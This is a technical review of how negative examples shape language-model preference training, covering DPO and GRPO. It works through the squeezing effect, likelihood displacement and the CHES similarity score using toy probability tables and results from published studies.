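$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer that occurs among the rejected responses but not the preferred ones ends up with a probability of zero, whether it is slightly wrong or absurd. But if an answer occurs in neither set, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the formula doesn't determine the answer's probability. A plausible error missing from both sets could therefore keep a nonzero probability. So even if the quality of the rejected responses hardly matters, which errors they contain may still matter.

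### What to do with difficult pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call a pair difficult when a language model has given its two responses similar ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the results got worse as the pairs got more difficult. They suspect likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability along with the rejected one. Instead of discarding the difficult pairs, they changed the procedure:

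1. Sort the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs from the largest difference in ratings to the smallest.
2. Run DPO in that order on the pairs whose ratings differ by at least half a point.
3. Take the remaining 7,387 pairs and fine-tune the model on the preferred responses only.

The AlpacaEval score was 14.4, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO. Stopping after the second step, or continuing with DPO on the difficult pairs, gave lower scores. But the third step never uses the rejected responses, so the experiment shows that difficult pairs contain useful good answers and doesn't support training against near misses.

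The improvement also depends on the test and the settings. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, the score fell from 20.4 to 16.6. The AlpacaEval score dropped to 6.5 when Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from half a point to one point, and it was 7.1 when they measured difficulty with a reward model instead of ratings, both below the score for ordinary DPO.

### Weak responses over weaker ones

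Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can learn much from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, so the preferred response is not all that matters. They hypothesize that the difference between the two responses can be enough for the model to learn which way to improve.

In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold headings in a response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with three headings preferred over two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to add more headings without stopping at three. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1.

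The main experiment started from the same Tulu model that Pan and colleagues used. The preferred responses came from a model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 1.5 billion, and no judge checked which was better. The average score on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave an average of 63.0.

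Geng and colleagues also found that improving the preferred responses helped little once they were about as good as the model's own. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because the two groups measured different things. The largest effect in the table above is on AlpacaEval, which depends on a judge's taste, while the mathematics scores after DPO differ by at most 2.2 points.

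The two studies' findings are closer on rejected responses. Geng and colleagues trained on 21 combinations of models and found that results improved as the gap in quality between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. A small gap was sometimes harmful. Training the Tulu model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse, possibly because the rejected responses were better than its own and it learned to avoid good behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar failure. The developers switched to stronger models for generating responses and got no improvement, probably because the rejected responses had become too good.

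The style problem returns here as well. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that when one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, their habits reveal which is which. If the two use some feature, such as bullet points, in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their responses, that feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy

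$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, this is 75%. Curci and colleagues trained a small open model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on pairs from several such fixed combinations, and its average score on four tests fell by 0.1 points. With responses from many models and a judge, the average rose by 4.8 points. Similarly, a model trained on any set of engineered errors from a single author may learn to avoid the author's habits instead of the errors.

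### When in training negatives help

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied how the effects of preferred and rejected responses change during DPO training. They recorded the fully trained model's answers to a set of prompts, then went back to versions saved during training. For each version, they split the next training step into two parts, one raising the probability of the preferred responses and the other lowering that of the rejected ones, and calculated whether each part would make the final answers more likely.

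For prompts like those in the training data, the model's answers were shaped mostly by raising the probability of the preferred responses, and lowering that of the rejected ones had no clear role. For prompts from another dataset, the preferred responses at first moved the model towards its final answers while the rejected ones held it back, and later these roles reversed. With Qwen3-1.7B, the reversal came between steps 120 and 150. It also occurred when the model generated new pairs during training, which suggests that it doesn't depend on using old data.

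Holding the model back seems useful. Win rates fell when Wang and colleagues removed rejected responses from the early phase or preferred ones from the late phase. They then shifted the weight gradually from preferred to rejected responses. After standard DPO, Qwen3-1.7B beat its earlier version in 72% of comparisons, and several of these schedules raised this to between 84% and 88%. For Llama-3-8B, the figure rose from 67% to between 70% and 78%. These win rates don't correct for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

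In two reinforcement-learning methods, the negative examples worked against the final answers throughout. Wang and colleagues interpret this as keeping the model open to alternatives. The best strength for the negative examples varied between models.

When DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, the rejected responses matter most for new prompts late in training, when training has already made many of those responses unlikely. Ren finds that pushing hard against outputs that are already unlikely does harm. A developer who wants to rely on rejected responses late in training therefore has good reason to collect new ones.

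### When plausibility helps

None of these DPO studies sorted rejected responses by how likely the model was to write them. They test quality, which is a different thing. However, the mathematics in Geng and colleagues gives a reason to expect that plausibility matters too. They analyse a simple yes/no classifier, the student, that learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a weaker teacher. Each of the three is a direction in space, and its skill α is the cosine of its angle to the perfect direction. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student improves if

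$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_\Delta) > 0$$

The subscripts *c*, *r* and 0 stand for the preferred teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. The vector $e_0$ is the student's error, which is the part of its direction perpendicular to the perfect direction, and $e_\Delta$ is the preferred teacher's error minus the rejected teacher's.

In one example, the student has a skill of 0.6, the preferred teacher 0.7 and the rejected teacher 0.6. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the left side is 0.06. If the rejected labels are the student's own, it is 0.45, because the training pushes directly against the student's errors. The student's own errors therefore give a signal seven times as strong here as those of an equally skilled teacher whose errors are unrelated.

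The result may not carry over fully to language models, because a yes/no question has only one alternative to the wrong answer. When there are more alternatives, a plausible error has to meet further conditions to be a good negative example. It has to be likely under the current model, not just under the model at the start of training. It also has to be clearly worse than the preferred response, which rules out mislabelled negatives and many near misses, and it should not differ from that response consistently in style. The preferred response should be at least about as good as what the model already writes.

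The model probably also needs to have partly learned the right answer. If Hamdan and Yuret are right, their wrong answers worked because Mistral-7B had already learned most of the science. A model that has never learned what a compound is can stop choosing "salt water" and still have to guess among the other three answers.

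## Where does the probability go when an error is suppressed?

When training lowers the probability of "salt water", the softmax redistributes the lost probability among the other answers. Most of it goes to answers that were already likely, whether they are right or wrong.

### One step against an error

To suppress an error *e*, a developer can reverse ordinary fine-tuning and take a step that lowers log *p*(*e*) instead of raising it. The slope of log *p*(*e*) is $1 - p_e$ with respect to the error's own logit and $-p_v$ with respect to the logit of any other answer *v*. A step of size *s* therefore changes the logits by

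$$\Delta z_e = -s\,(1 - p_e), \qquad \Delta z_v = +s\,p_v \quad (v \neq e)$$

Suppressing an error lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for RLVR, so penalising a less likely token raises the most likely token's logit the most.

The table applies the rule to invented probabilities for one right answer and three wrong ones, with *s* = 1 and the logits updated directly.

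| | Tempting error | Right answer | Other error | Unlikely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer ranks second** | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| After a step against the tempting error | 32.4% | 43.3% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| After a step against the unlikely error instead | 57.9% | 28.5% | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| **Right answer ranks third** | 50% | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| After a step against the tempting error | 32.4% | 18.6% | 43.3% | 5.6% |

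In the second row, the tempting error's logit falls by 0.5, which multiplies its probability by 0.61, and the right answer's logit rises by 0.3, which multiplies its probability by 1.35. Dividing by the new total makes the probabilities sum to one again. The right answer gains about three-quarters of the probability that the tempting error loses and becomes the most probable answer.

The last row has the same numbers in a different order. Here the other error is the most likely answer at 43.3%, and the right answer has only 18.6%. The developer penalised the right target, but the model still gives a different wrong answer.

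The result in the third row is worse. The developer penalised an answer that really was wrong, but the tempting error became more likely and the right answer less likely.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the pattern in the third row the *squeezing effect*: pushing down an unlikely output moves probability towards the output that was already most likely. For a small step, the rule above gives the change in any other answer's probability as

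$$\Delta p_v \approx s\,p_v\,\Bigl(p_v + p_e - \sum_j p_j^2\Bigr)$$

The sum runs over all the answers, including the error. It equals one when the model is certain and is close to zero when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Another answer gains probability only if its probability plus that of the penalised error exceeds the sum.

For the probabilities in the table, the sum is 0.365. The tempting error's probability of 0.50 already exceeds this, so penalising it raises the probability of every other answer. The unlikely error has a probability of only 0.05. When training penalises it, the right answer loses probability because 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 is below 0.365, while the tempting error gains because 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 is above it.

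Ren and Sutherland proved two results for a simple classifier with a softmax. The penalised output always loses probability, and the likeliest of the other outputs always gains. They also describe three tendencies:

- Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- The effect is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, which makes the sum in the formula larger.
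- It is also stronger when the penalised output is less likely, which makes $p_e$ smaller.

Ren explains the effect with two outputs, one with a logit of −10 and the other with a logit of +10. The unlikely output's probability is a tiny number divided by a total that comes almost entirely from the likely output. Raising the likely output's logit increases that total more than raising any other logit would, so it efficiently shrinks the unlikely output's share.

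Ren and Sutherland also simulated the effect with 50 possible outputs. When each had a probability of about 2%, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the others. They then gave a few outputs most of the probability and penalised the most likely one. The probability it lost went to the other likely outputs, and the unlikely ones hardly changed. But when they penalised an output with a probability of about one in 100,000, the most likely output gained probability and all the others lost it, including some that had been fairly likely. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 outputs, and a language model usually chooses among more than 50,000 tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these simulations, which don't involve a language model, and finds the same squeezing.

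### Finding the missing probability in DPO

The squeezing effect offers an explanation for why preference training with DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely. DPO widens the gap between the two as intended, but after several passes through the data, both often have a lower probability than before. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, every other response they tracked also became less likely, including rephrasings of the two responses, answers to other questions and scrambled words. Since the probabilities still had to sum to one, some responses they weren't tracking must have become more likely.

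To find where the probability went, they gave the model the question and the preferred response up to each position, and recorded the probability of the most likely next token, whatever it was. The logarithms of these probabilities summed to −113 at the start of DPO and −63 after eight passes. For a response of 100 tokens, that would mean the typical probability of the most likely token rose from 32% to 53%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself by less, from −130 to −90.

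Ren repeated the measurement with random words in place of the response so far, and the most likely tokens gained probability there too. The growing confidence was therefore not limited to sensible text.

These favourite tokens don't form a response the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preferred response's text, not from the previous favourite. But they show that the model became more certain at each position. Ren suggests that this is why models sometimes get stuck on a phrase after DPO. In one example, a model repeatedly thanks the user for "using me". The explanation fits the measurements, but the experiments don't isolate squeezing as the cause of the repetition.

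Squeezing can also get stronger as DPO succeeds, because each pass makes the rejected responses less likely. DPO limits this by giving less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a fairly well-separated pair can keep between 1% and 20% of its full weight when its rejected response is already improbable. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, longer fine-tuning before DPO left the model more concentrated on a few outputs, which made the tracked responses lose probability faster during DPO.

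### Why the preferred response doesn't fully prevent it

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and for a single choice this cancels the squeezing exactly. As in ordinary fine-tuning, a step of size *s* towards the right answer *r* raises its logit by $s(1 - p_r)$ and lowers every other logit by $s\,p_v$. Adding the step against the error gives

$$\Delta z_r = +s, \qquad \Delta z_e = -s, \qquad \Delta z_v = 0 \text{ for all other answers}$$

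A paired step would also have fixed the last row of the table, where a wrong answer became the most likely one. It raises the right answer from 15% to 43%, lowers the tempting error from 50% to 20%, and leaves the other error near its old level, at 32%.

Whole responses are different because the model chooses each token based on the previous ones. Suppose the preferred response begins "The compound is table salt" and the rejected one "The compound is salt water". After "The compound is", training raises the probability of "table" and lowers that of "salt", so the side effects cancel. But training then lowers the probability of "water" after "The compound is salt", and the preferred response has no token in that context to balance the penalty. The squeezing can then accumulate over the rest of the response.

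Ren tested this with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. The training sequences were random, and the preferred and rejected sequences had equal length and weight. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. When Ren added the rejected sequences, the predictions became more concentrated, so the paired updates had not cancelled.

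Ren summarises this as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." A sentence can have several good continuations, and different preferred responses raise the probability of different ones. Rejected responses also differ, but penalising them tends to raise the probability of the same few continuations, which were already the most likely. The experiment shows that squeezing can build up in this way, but it used random sequences, so it doesn't show how much squeezing matters in ordinary text.

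*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats likelihood displacement, a drop in the preferred response's probability, as another name for the squeezing effect. Distinguishing the two is more useful, because a preferred response can also lose probability when it closely resembles the rejected one.

### Why likely errors are safer targets

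The formula gives a reason to train against plausible errors that doesn't depend on how much the model learns from them. The more likely the penalised error, the less probability another answer needs to gain from the penalty. If the error has more than half of the probability, a small step raises the probability of every other answer, however unlikely. Penalising an improbable error, by contrast, mostly raises the probability of answers that were already likely.

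Squeezing is weaker in on-policy training because a model rarely samples improbable tokens, whereas off-policy responses may be improbable for the model being trained. Ren points to studies in which on-policy DPO worked better than off-policy DPO, as expected from the squeezing effect. But Ren and Sutherland suspect that weaker squeezing is only part of the reason.

Unlikelihood training pushes less hard against unlikely errors. It changes the logits in the same directions as the rule above, but multiplies the step by $p_e/(1 - p_e)$, which is 1 for an error at 50% and about 0.05 for one at 5%. In RLVR, the model rarely samples an unlikely error, but a single such sample can still cause squeezing. DPO has no such protection against squeezing at the start of training, when it weights all pairs equally.

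Zhang and colleagues add this protection to DPO by giving less weight to unlikely rejected responses. The weight falls towards zero when a response's average log-probability per token drops below a chosen floor. They tested their method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model. On MMMU, a test of questions about images, the model scored 70.2 before training, 71.1 after plain DPO and 74.6 after their method. On MMBench, a similar test, plain DPO left the score at 84.9 and their method raised it to 89.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the weight, but their method also changes the fine-tuning before DPO and adds newly sampled errors.

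### The answer in second place

Suppressing a likely error doesn't guarantee that the right answer gains the most probability. The next table shows the same step against the tempting error when the right answer initially ranks third.

| Steps | Tempting error | Other error | Right answer | Unlikely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 43% | 19% | 6% |
| 2 | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
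| 3 | 4% | 75% | 17% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 93% | 6% | 1% |

The right answer's probability rises for two steps, then falls below where it started. By the third step the tempting error has become unlikely, and continuing to penalise it moves probability to another wrong answer, which is now the most likely one. A developer who checked only the tempting error would see its probability fall almost to zero and miss that the model's chance of being wrong had risen from 85% to 94%.

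Stopping early would limit the damage, but the model would still prefer a wrong answer. Pairing the error with the right answer would help more, as shown above. Sampling new errors throughout training would also let it penalise the other error once that error became the most likely.

The mathematics of this option is encouraging. Suppose the developer penalises every wrong answer the model samples, all with the same strength, and the checker makes no mistakes. On average, this lowers the total probability of all the errors. That total is one minus the probability of the right answer, so lowering it is the same as raising the right answer. For small steps, the right answer's logit rises on average by

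$$\Delta z_r = s\,p_r\,(1 - p_r)$$

and the logits of all the errors fall. The result holds even though the developer never shows the model a right answer. But progress is slow if the model hardly knows the answer: the rise is 0.21*s* when the right answer has a probability of 30%, and 0.01*s* when it has 1%. A model that gives the right answer no probability at all gains nothing.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) examines GRPO, a form of RLVR that scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem. It took a single training step on each mathematics problem, restarting from the original model each time. Some correct solutions barely gained probability or lost some, although the penalised errors were the model's own. This happened partly because the wrong solutions contained correct steps, which the calculation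 with four separate answers leaves out.

### Making the rejected response likely first

If unlikely rejected responses cause the trouble, a developer can make them likely before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland tested this rather odd remedy on Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small open model, with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with preferred and rejected replies:

1. Fine-tune the model for two passes on both responses in each pair, as if both were good. The comparison model trains only on the preferred ones.
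2. Run the same DPO training on both models.

They then had two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, compare the trained models' answers to about 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model that had first trained on both responses.

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

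Before DPO, the model was slightly worse, as expected after training on bad replies. After DPO, it was better, though the judges disagreed about how much. The probability measurements support the explanation. When DPO began, the model's most probable tokens lost probability instead of gaining it, and the probabilities of the other tracked responses declined more slowly.

The comparison left out responses that collapsed into repetition. These were less common with the new method, so the comparison may understate its benefit. But the model saw twice as many responses during fine-tuning, and some of the improvement could come from the additional text.

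Ren considers the method fairly safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the preferred one. But DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from the rejected responses, which matters more if they contain dangerous or offensive material. Ren suggests removing such material first or cutting the responses into short pieces. Fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable responses instead could make the model's predictions less concentrated when DPO starts.

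For factual errors, the remedy would mean teaching the model falsehoods and then removing them. It would also be unnecessary for plausible errors, which the model is already likely to produce. The experiment is more relevant to a developer who has a collection of someone else's errors and can't easily sample new ones.

### One error in many wordings

Each answer in the tables is a single option, but a model can express the same claim in many ways. When training makes one sentence less likely, the most likely alternative may be a paraphrase of it.

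*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, forget facts about authors. The model originally said that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Training against this sentence with a method that resembles DPO without the preferred response lowered its measured probability from 0.98 to 0.06. Asked again, the model still said that she wrote in English, in different words: "She mainly writes in English." A cruder method, which only lowered the log-probability of the original responses, turned another answer into the word "always" repeated over and over.

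Li and colleagues also use the term "squeezing effect" for the shift to paraphrases, although the sentence they penalised had a very high probability. To counter it, they penalise both the original sentence and the outputs to which the model currently gives the highest probability. One version does this for individual tokens and another for whole responses sampled from the model. In their tests, both versions removed the targeted knowledge more thoroughly than earlier methods and better preserved the model's other knowledge.

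They wanted to remove a fact, so they could penalise every confident answer to the question. A developer who wants to correct an error has to check each new output before penalising it, because the model's confident outputs may include the right answer. The example also shows why the probability of the original sentence is a poor measure of success, since it can fall by more than nine-tenths while the model continues to make the same claim.

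### Effects on other questions

The softmax calculation also assumes that training changes the logits directly and for one question only. But training changes parameters that the model uses for every question. If a model learns not to say "salt water" when asked for a compound, it might also become less likely to say it when asked for a mixture, where the answer would be right.

According to Ren, the effect on another response depends on how severe the squeezing was for the original question, how similar the two cases are for the model, and how much probability the model already gives the other response. Two cases are similar in this sense if training on one changes the parameters in ways that also affect the other, which may not match which questions a person would call similar.

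In one pass over 5,000 pairs, DPO directly raises each preferred response's probability once, while suppressing the rejected response in each of the other 4,999 pairs may lower it slightly. Ren argues that the accumulation of these small decreases is the main reason preferred responses eventually lose probability.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds conflicts between questions. It analyses training that rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. Updates for some problems, which the paper assumes are the harder ones, can lower the model's average success on a single attempt. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the effect of negative examples from the logits to the parameters. It finds that prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply,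 and that a training method designed to avoid these sharp regions reduces the squeezing.

None of this predicts how a model's answer to a particular question will change. Ren reduces the similarity between two cases to a single number and assumes that number stays fairly stable during training, although the parameters can also change the direction of an update as it spreads. The analysis also simplifies the network's architecture. Ren cautions that a model that becomes more confident in a set of correct responses hasn't necessarily become better at reasoning or at answering new questions. A developer who suppresses "salt water" on the compound question still has to test the model on the question about mixtures.

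## Why can training against a near miss weaken the right answer?

Training a model to make a near miss less likely can also make the right answer less likely, because the two have a lot in common in a real network. Pairing an error with the right answer looked like a safe way to suppress the error only because the calculation treated the logits as independent.

### Two ways to widen a gap

Training with the DPO loss can make the right answer less likely because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose the preferred response starts at a probability of 40% and the rejected one at 10%.

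| | Preferred | Rejected | Ratio | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| Outcome A | 80% | 4% | 20 | 16% |
| Outcome B | 20% | 1% | 20 | 79% |

Both outcomes have the same loss, although in outcome B the model gives the preferred response half as often as before. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss can approach its minimum just because the rejected response's probability goes to zero, as long as the preferred response's doesn't. The logarithm also gives more weight to changes in the less likely response's probability. Here, taking one percentage point from the rejected response widens the gap about four times as much as adding one to the preferred response.

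*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for outcomes like B. Displacement is *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. Little has changed if "table salt" loses probability to "Table salt", but if "sodium" gains it instead, training has replaced one error with another.

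### One prompt and one word

Earlier studies attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training examples or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested for displacement in nearly the simplest possible setting, where a model answers with a single token whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

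| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
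| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred token lost between 21 and 96 percentage points of probability. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred word, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial fine-tuning and with a different preference loss, so neither the fine-tuning nor the original loss explains the effect. But repeated training on a single prompt is artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often catastrophic displacement happens in ordinary training.

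### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

At each position, the network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding* $h$. Every token $z$ also has a list of the same length, its *unembedding* $W_z$. The token's logit is the dot product of $h$ and $W_z$, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

DPO can widen the gap between two tokens by changing their unembeddings or by changing $h$. Razin and colleagues proved that if $h$ stays fixed, the preferred token never loses probability in this single-token setting. This matches the calculation with independent logits. But training also moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected one's, and this affects every token:

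$$\Delta z_v = s\,W_v \cdot (W_{+} - W_{-})$$

Here $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the logit of token *v*, and *s* is the size of the step. In an invented example, each token has two numbers. The first represents disagreement, and the second represents how ordinary the word is as a reply. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). With "No" preferred over "Never", the direction is (−1, 1). The table uses *s* = 0.5 and leaves out the changes to the unembeddings.

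| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.5 | 70% | 31.6% |
| Never | −1.5 | 10% | 1.7% |
| Yes | +1.5 | 20% | 66.7% |

As intended, the step raised "No" from 7 times as likely as "Never" to 19 times. But "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moved it away from disagreement in general, which favours "Yes".

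If the training pair is "No" over "Yes" instead, the direction is (4, 0). "Yes" loses, while "No" and "Never" both gain. Because the logit of "Never" rises faster, "No" could eventually lose probability to "Never", but the output would still express disagreement.

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers without such neat meanings. Razin and colleagues found that the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$ often has a large part unrelated to the preferred token, which explains how unrelated or opposite words can gain probability. Their theory treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, although in practice the embeddings all depend on the same network weights. It also describes the change at one moment, not over a whole training run.

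### A score for harmful pairs

For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues add up the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of a response, and compare the two sums. The result is the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = S_{+} \cdot S_{-} - \lVert S_{+} \rVert^2, \qquad S_{\pm} = \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^{\pm}_{<k}}$$

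The sum $S_{+}$ is for the preferred response and $S_{-}$ is for the rejected one. The notation $y_{<k}$ means the tokens before position *k*. The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself. Two identical responses score zero, and a pair with little in common scores well below zero. In the underlying theorem, each pair of embeddings has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive and set them all to one.

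They scored every pair in UltraFeedback, formed five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses. Neither did the similarity of the embeddings at the end of the two responses. So a pair of responses with nearly the same wording isn't necessarily harmful to train on.

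The score also depends on length. Almost all the dot products between embeddings are positive, so a long rejected response raises the score even if its content is quite different. Razin and colleagues therefore used averages instead of sums when they later filtered data.

A more basic limitation is that each embedding reflects only the text before the token it predicts. If two responses differ only in their last token, all their embeddings match and the pair scores zero, as if they were identical. Every pair in the one-word experiment also scores zero, so the score can't distinguish a preference for "No" over "Never" from a preference for "Yes" over "No".

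### Training to refuse, and refusing less

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each request in a safety test, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the share of training requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

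The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. As in the example of preferring "No" over "Never", training made one refusal less likely and compliance more likely. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the pairs. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied had a similar effect, but this is less surprising because the preferred response was itself unsafe.

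But a second refusal is also acceptable, so it is a mislabelled negative rather than a near miss. The experiment is stronger evidence against using acceptable answers as negatives than against using real errors that resemble the right answer. Razin and colleagues don't claim the effect is universal. DPO usually improves models, which suggests displacement is often benign.

### Near misses in RLVR

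The models in the refusal experiment wrote both responses themselves, so on-policy data doesn't prevent displacement. RLVR has a milder form of it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* found that some right solutions gained little probability or lost some after a GRPO step, which it calls "lazy likelihood displacement". With only the rewards and no penalties, many of these solutions gained several times as much probability.

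Gains were smallest on problems whose wrong attempts were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format. One such task is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong attempt lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when picking the odd ones, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of the attempt equally, including the correct steps.

GRPO's weights may make this worse. If a fraction *p* of the attempts at a problem are right, each right attempt gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When seven of eight attempts are right, these weights are 0.38 and −2.65. GRPO therefore penalizes wrong attempts most heavily on problems the model usually solves, and those attempts are probably often near misses.

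The proposed remedy reduces the penalty for some tokens:

1. For each token in a wrong attempt, estimate from the embeddings and the model's prediction errors how much penalising it would hold back the right attempts.
2. Compare this with a threshold that reflects how strongly the right attempts support one another.
3. Weaken the penalty on tokens above the threshold and keep it on the others.

In the example, the tokens above the threshold include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs. Removing the penalty from these tokens helped the correct solutions more than removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

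The average score on five mathematics tests was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, depending on the model and training set. The largest gain, from 33.9 to 36.3 for Qwen2.5-3B, came from solving one more problem on one competition test and five more on another. Scores on the other three tests changed by −1.0, +0.4 and −3.1 points, so the gain is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

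Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards but no penalties raised its average accuracy from 19.1 to 39.8, compared with 41.1 for ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement therefore didn't need penalties. Removing them seems to have lowered accuracy slightly, even though right solutions often gained more probability without them.

### Collapse in search agents

The problem is more serious for models that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write a query, read the retrieved passages, and then either search again or answer. With GRPO, the reward fell to zero within 300 steps for all four models.

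In the run that Deng and colleagues describe in most detail, the probability of right attempts was flat at first, even though rewards rose. It declined slowly from about step 60 and sharply after step 120, when the updates became very large and training broke down. They call this a "death spiral". As right attempts lose probability, the model samples more low-confidence text, and penalising unlikely text has stronger side effects, as with the squeezing effect.

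They give two reasons why searching makes displacement worse. First, right and wrong attempts often begin the same way. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong attempts retrieved the same documents as a right attempt's query. GRPO penalised these good queries because of what came later, so they were in effect mislabelled negatives. Second, the retrieved passages are text the model didn't write, which makes its own next words less likely, and this effect grew with each search.

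The remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the total probability of a query or other action in an attempt that did at least as well as the average. The penalty applies only to the tokens that lost probability. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, but training remained stable with a weight of 0.2.

The average share of exactly right answers on seven question sets rose from 35% to 48% for the 7-billion-parameter base model. For the 3-billion-parameter base model, it rose from 31% to 36%, or to 44% with a variant that encourages more searches. The baseline figures are an earlier study's best results before collapse, which favours the baseline.

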